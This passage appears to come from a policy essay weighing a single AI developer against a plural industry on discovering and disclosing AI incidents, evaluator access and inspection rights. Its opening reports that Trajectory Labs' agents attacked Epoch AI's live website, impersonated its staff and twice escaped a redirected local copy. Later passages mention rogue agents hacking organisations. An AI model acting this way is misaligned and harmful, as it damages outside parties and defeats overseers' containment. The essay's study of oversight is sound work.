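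*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an accident in October at Trajectory Labs, a smaller evaluator, which had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to break into the database and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but twice they worked out that it was a copy and found their way back to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events and reports that the agents reached no private data.

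Both organisations published reports on 13 November, though no law required them to. Trajectory described a gap in its supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before testing on someone's systems, monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks both stayed honest because each knew the other would publish. According to the fifth premise, this pressure would come from rivals, but in this case it came from a victim.

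| Organisation | Knew of the failure | Told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 19 July | 21 July | 2 days |
| Anthropic (first three incidents) | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| AISI | 28 July | By 4 August | About 7 days |
| Trajectory Labs | October at the earliest | 13 November | At most about 6 weeks |
| Google | End of July | 18 September | About 7 weeks |

The evaluators weren't faster than the quickest developers. AISI and Trajectory were more willing to describe their own mistakes than Google was, but Irregular, also an evaluator, was much less forthcoming. METR took months to publish two security problems of its own. In August, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Evidently, being outside a developer doesn't make an organisation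 open about its mistakes. AISI's public duty and lack of a product to sell may matter more.

### What outside evaluators depend on

Outside investigators can learn a lot from public traces. Volunteers found the wiki that OpenAI's agents were using. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a web security service to trace agent activity back to at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incident then known, and links some of it to OpenAI's agents.

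But such traces are limited. For *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026), Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues spent 48 hours examining public evidence that agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations. Some records had disappeared or were out of reach, so they couldn't rule out that the agents had obtained sensitive data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that an agent's written reasoning and tool use can reveal the cause of an incident, but the developer usually holds the records of both.

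Anthropic has offered more access than OpenAI did. For its four break-ins, Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from beyond the dates of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The preparations had already turned up the fourth incident. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic went further in October and gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees. An evaluator with standing access could notice a failure before the developer does, which is impossible for an evaluator that arrives only after the failure is announced.

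Access is of limited use if the evaluator can't risk saying anything unwelcome. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR needs good working relationships with companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

METR has nevertheless disagreed with a developer in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication,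 but Anthropic neither used the veto nor redacted anything. METR can more easily risk displeasing one developer when it has four to study. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a single pilot, according to Trajectory Labs' event page *Could Frontier Labs’ Internal Agents Already Go Rogue?*.

A single evaluator, even a good one, is also not enough. METR has worked on the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI planned to have it review the British one. If METR's methods can't detect a certain kind of failure, all three investigations may miss it, much as one mistake at Irregular affected four developers. A sole developer would need several evaluators with different methods and separate funding, at least one of them public. The evaluators would also have to be free to share findings with each other without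 the developer's permission.

### If the developer refuses access

If one of four companies keeps evaluators out, journalists and customers can see that its competitors allow evaluations, and may wonder why it doesn't. A sole developer has no competitors to be compared with, and it can wait for evaluators to soften their terms because they have no other frontier models to study.

Supporters of a single project can answer that access shouldn't depend on an invitation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant, and the utilities can't send them away. A law creating a single AI project could give inspectors the same right to enter, read transcripts, run unreleased models and publish what they find. Some developers might already accept something similar. Forkast reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for mandatory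 safety standards enforced by third-party auditors.

With rights like these, a sole developer could plausibly match today's plural industry on first discovery and beat it on full discovery. No AI developer has yet worked under them, so this is untested. The rights would also have to be in place before the project became powerful enough to resist them. If the government ran the project, it would be inspecting itself, as it did with the shuttle.

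An inspector's authority depends on what happens when the developer ignores a warning. The regulator could close Peach Bottom because other power stations could supply electricity. After the Columbia accident, NASA grounded the shuttle for nearly two and a half years, and American astronauts travelled to the space station on Russian rockets. If the only frontier developer had to stop, its users would have no equivalent to switch to, and officials would face heavy pressure to let it continue.
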